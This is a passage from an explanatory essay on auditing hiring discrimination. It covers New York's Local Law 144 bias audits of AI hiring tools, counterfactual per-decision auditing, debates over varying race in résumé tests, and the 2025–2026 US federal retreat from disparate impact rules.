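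For tools that score applicants, the auditor counts how many people in each group scored above the median. This can mislead if the employer interviews only the top tenth, because two groups that are equally common in the upper half may be very unequal in that top tenth.

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for these audits and found 116, covering about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies. In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, never by sex alone.

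The data behind the ratios were often poor. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer's published audit may include little or no data on its own applicants. Auditors may also use test data when real data are too scarce, and at least one used scores from a random number generator.

Missing information about race or sex affected 83 per cent of the audits. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the extreme cases. If x applicants are of unknown group,

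selected / (applied + x) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applied + x)

Suppose a tool selected 45 of 100 known Black applicants and half of the white applicants, so the ratio of their selection rates was 0.9. If another 50 applicants of unknown race were all Black, the true selection rate for Black applicants could be anywhere from 45 / 150 to 95 / 150, depending on how many of the 50 were selected, and the ratio could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.27. By this method, 70 per cent of the published ratios could be below 0.8. This is a worst case, since the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28 per cent.

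Enforcement has been weak too. The State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had found one problem in 32 published audits, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75 per cent never reached the right department. The city has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

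No one knows how many employers ignore the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their tools. A missing audit may mean a violation or a tool that the law doesn't cover, a problem that *Null Compliance* (2024) calls "null compliance."

Even a perfect audit of this kind would not show why a ratio is low. The tool may respond to race, it may reward internships that other companies handed out unfairly, or a recruitment drive may have attracted many weaker applicants from one group. An employer needs to know the cause because the remedies differ.

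### From single decisions to group gaps

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* tries to connect the two kinds of evidence. For each applicant, the method replaces the protected details, such as sex and race, with those of the favoured group, and scores the application again. The change in score is that person's shift. The method flags the decision if the shift carries the score across the cut-off. When a score is a weighted sum of its inputs, the groups' average scores differ by

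score gap = difference between the groups' average shifts + gap due to all other inputs

so shifts measured one person at a time add up to the direct part of the group gap.

Despite its title, the study contains no hiring decisions. It uses two standard benchmark datasets. Adult records whether Americans earned over $50,000, and COMPAS contains risk assessments of criminal defendants. The author trained simple models on these datasets and included the protected attributes as inputs.

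A counterfactual probe may find only a small part of the gap between groups, as in the COMPAS results. The model gave white defendants the favourable low-risk rating 27 percentage points more often than Black defendants, but switching race changed only 2.7 per cent of decisions. Correcting those decisions raised the impact ratio from 0.645 to 0.703, still well below 0.8. The remaining gap came through inputs such as previous offences. Whether that gap is unfair depends partly on whether the police recorded offences evenly, which no test of the model can establish.

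Corrections can also have the unwelcome effect of lowering the overall acceptance rate. On the Adult dataset, they raised the ratio for women from 0.078 to 0.449. But of the 8.0 per cent of decisions that the method flagged, only 0.9 points were rejections that became acceptances, while 7.1 points were acceptances that became rejections. The share of people accepted would therefore have fallen from 12.8 to about 6.6 per cent.

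The study also reports a detection score of 0.963 out of 1 on the Adult dataset. This is weak evidence that the method works, because the study counts a decision as biased if the rerun changes it, and then detects bias from the size of the change in the same rerun.

### Can a tester vary race alone?

A paired test measures only part of the problem, and some scholars argue that it also misrepresents that part.

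Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that testers can treat race as something they can switch only by reducing it to its outward signs, such as skin colour. If race is instead a social category, made up of the meanings and practices attached to those signs, changing a sign is not the same as changing someone's race. Kohler-Hausmann also calls discrimination a "thick ethical concept", one that both describes and judges an act, as "cruel" does. Establishing that discrimination occurred therefore requires not only a causal effect but also an account of what the category means in society and a moral theory of fair treatment.

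Hu and Kohler-Hausmann developed the causal side of this argument in 2020. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, describe it as a problem of modularity, the assumption that one variable in a causal model can change while the others stay fixed. If names and schools are part of what makes up race, a tester can't change race while holding them fixed. The same line listing a degree from Howard, a historically Black university, may also mean something different on Greg's CV than on Jamal's.

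Matching can produce odd comparisons for the same reason. If a man and a woman give identical answers in interviews and both wear skirts and make-up, the tester has held clothing fixed but has compared a woman who follows the usual conventions with a man who breaks them.

One reply, from James Greiner and Donald Rubin in 2011, is that these tests vary the employer's perception of race, which a tester can control by making the same CV appear to come from a Black or a white applicant. Mossé and colleagues object that perceived race is entangled with other perceptions in the same way, since a reader who thinks an applicant is Black may also see the applicant's school and home town differently.

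Naftali Weinberger replied in 2022 that a name is a signal of race and need not be part of it, so a tester can vary the signal separately from race. Mossé and colleagues think this works only if race consists of little more than appearance and ancestry, a view that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject.

Their solution puts race and its components at different levels. They compare race to the colour red. If a bird pecks at anything red, it makes sense to say that redness causes the pecking, even though nobody can make an object red without making it a particular shade, such as crimson or scarlet. In the same way, race can cause worse treatment if changes in its various components have roughly the same effect. They add that a résumé test can reveal discrimination only if the people it compares ought to be treated similarly.

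These positions lead to different readings of the same résumé test:

| View | If white names get more callbacks | If there is no gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Kohler-Hausmann** | Calling it discrimination takes a further moral argument | The employer may still penalise other things that are part of race |
| **Greiner and Rubin** | Perceived race lowered the chances of a callback | The employer may not have perceived race |
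| **Weinberger** | A signal of race lowered the chances | Another signal might have an effect |
| **Mossé and colleagues** | Race lowered the chances, if other components act similarly | Other relevant comparisons might show a gap |

Researchers can at least partly test the last view by using several cues. Early evidence from language models is discouraging, because the cues for race that Tonneau and colleagues compared often gave conflicting results. Some of the disagreement comes from other things the cues change, but "the effect of race" may not be a single quantity in those models.

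On every view in this dispute, if testers assign names to CVs at random and employers call back fewer applicants with certain names, the names caused the difference. Careful researchers can report the effect of particular names on particular CVs, then argue separately that it should be called racial discrimination.

### Unequal accuracy

An employer who treats identical files equally can still make more mistakes about one group if the files are less informative for that group. Suppose each group has 100 people who would do a job well, and that references reveal this for 90 people in group A but only 60 in group B. An employer who hires everyone with such a reference, and no one else, treats matched applicants alike but misses 10 good candidates from group A and 40 from group B. The Heckman–Siegelman objection is related, but it concerns applications that are equally informative for both groups,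 where the groups differ in characteristics the applications leave out.

A measure called the equal opportunity difference captures this gap:

P(accepted | qualified, group B) − P(accepted | qualified, group A)

The difference here is 0.60 − 0.90, or −30 percentage points. To calculate it, the auditor must know whether each person was qualified, including those who were rejected. The third economist at the clinic got this information by screening a random sample of patients regardless of what the doctor had recommended, but few employers would hire at random to get it.

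### Other stages and other people

A test of one hiring stage can miss most of what happens to an applicant. In a later version of the review by Quillian and colleagues, which covers more than 13,000 applications, majority applicants received 145 per cent more job offers than minority applicants, up from 128 per cent in the earlier version. The correlation between discrimination before and after the interview was only 0.21.

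Small gaps also compound across stages. If a process has six stages and one group's pass rate at each is 96 per cent of the other's, every stage easily satisfies the four-fifths rule, but the ratio for the whole process is 0.96⁶, or about 0.78, which fails it.

When an AI model only advises, the outcome depends on whether people follow its advice. Suppose a model recommends 40 of 100 applicants from each group, and recruiters interview 36 of those recommended from group A but 28 from group B. The model has an impact ratio of 1, but the interview decisions have a ratio of 0.78. Recruiters could also correct a biased model. Local Law 144 covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule human judgement, so many advisory tools do not have to be audited.

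A tester can measure bias in how recruiters use a model's advice by showing them the same CV with the name and the model's recommendation each assigned at random. Recruiters show this bias if they are more likely to accept a recommendation to reject for one set of names than for another.

An average gap also cannot show which individuals were affected. In Kline and colleagues' experiment, employers contacted roughly 25 of every 100 applicants with white names and 23 of every 100 with Black names. The gap accounts for about two of the 77 applicants with Black names who were not contacted. An applicant chosen at random from those 77 therefore had about a 3 per cent chance of having missed a contact because of their name, or somewhat more if some employers favoured Black names and so offset part of the harm in the average.

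### The American retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact as far as the law allowed. In December the Justice Department removed the standard from its rules under Title VI, which bans racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money.

Other departments followed in 2026. The Transportation Department rescinded its disparate impact regulation in June (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026), and the Education Department rescinded its rule in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The health department stopped using disparate impact to determine discrimination (KFF, *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate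 impact in August (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026).

Some of these changes face challenges in court. In October, two organisations sued the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau for removing or narrowing three protections in its fair lending rules (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

The EEOC has withdrawn its advice on criminal records. It has also sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines on avoiding unintended discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. That description fits the Uniform Guidelines of 1978, which contain the four-fifths rule.

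These changes affect paired tests the least, because paired tests provide evidence of disparate treatment, which remains illegal. They may become more important as other ways to prove discrimination become unavailable.

Federal agencies now give impact ratios much less weight, but the ratios still have some legal uses. Workers can still sue under Title VII and state and local laws, unless the courts accept the Justice Department's constitutional objection. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court accepted that a large enough statistical disparity can itself be evidence of intentional discrimination.

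Evidence of systemic discrimination is the most vulnerable to the loss of disparate impact claims. An employer is not usually liable for another company's bias, so these claims were the main way to challenge a neutral rule that passes such bias on. An iterated audit can still show a government where to intervene, for example by targeting discrimination against people seeking their first job.

Group audits may also lose data. In July 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers count their workers by sex, race and type of job (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). The commission argued that the reports, which employers have filed since 1966, were burdensome and unnecessary for enforcing the law. Local Law 144 takes its racial and sex categories from the form used for these reports, so New York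 may have to write its own list if the form disappears.
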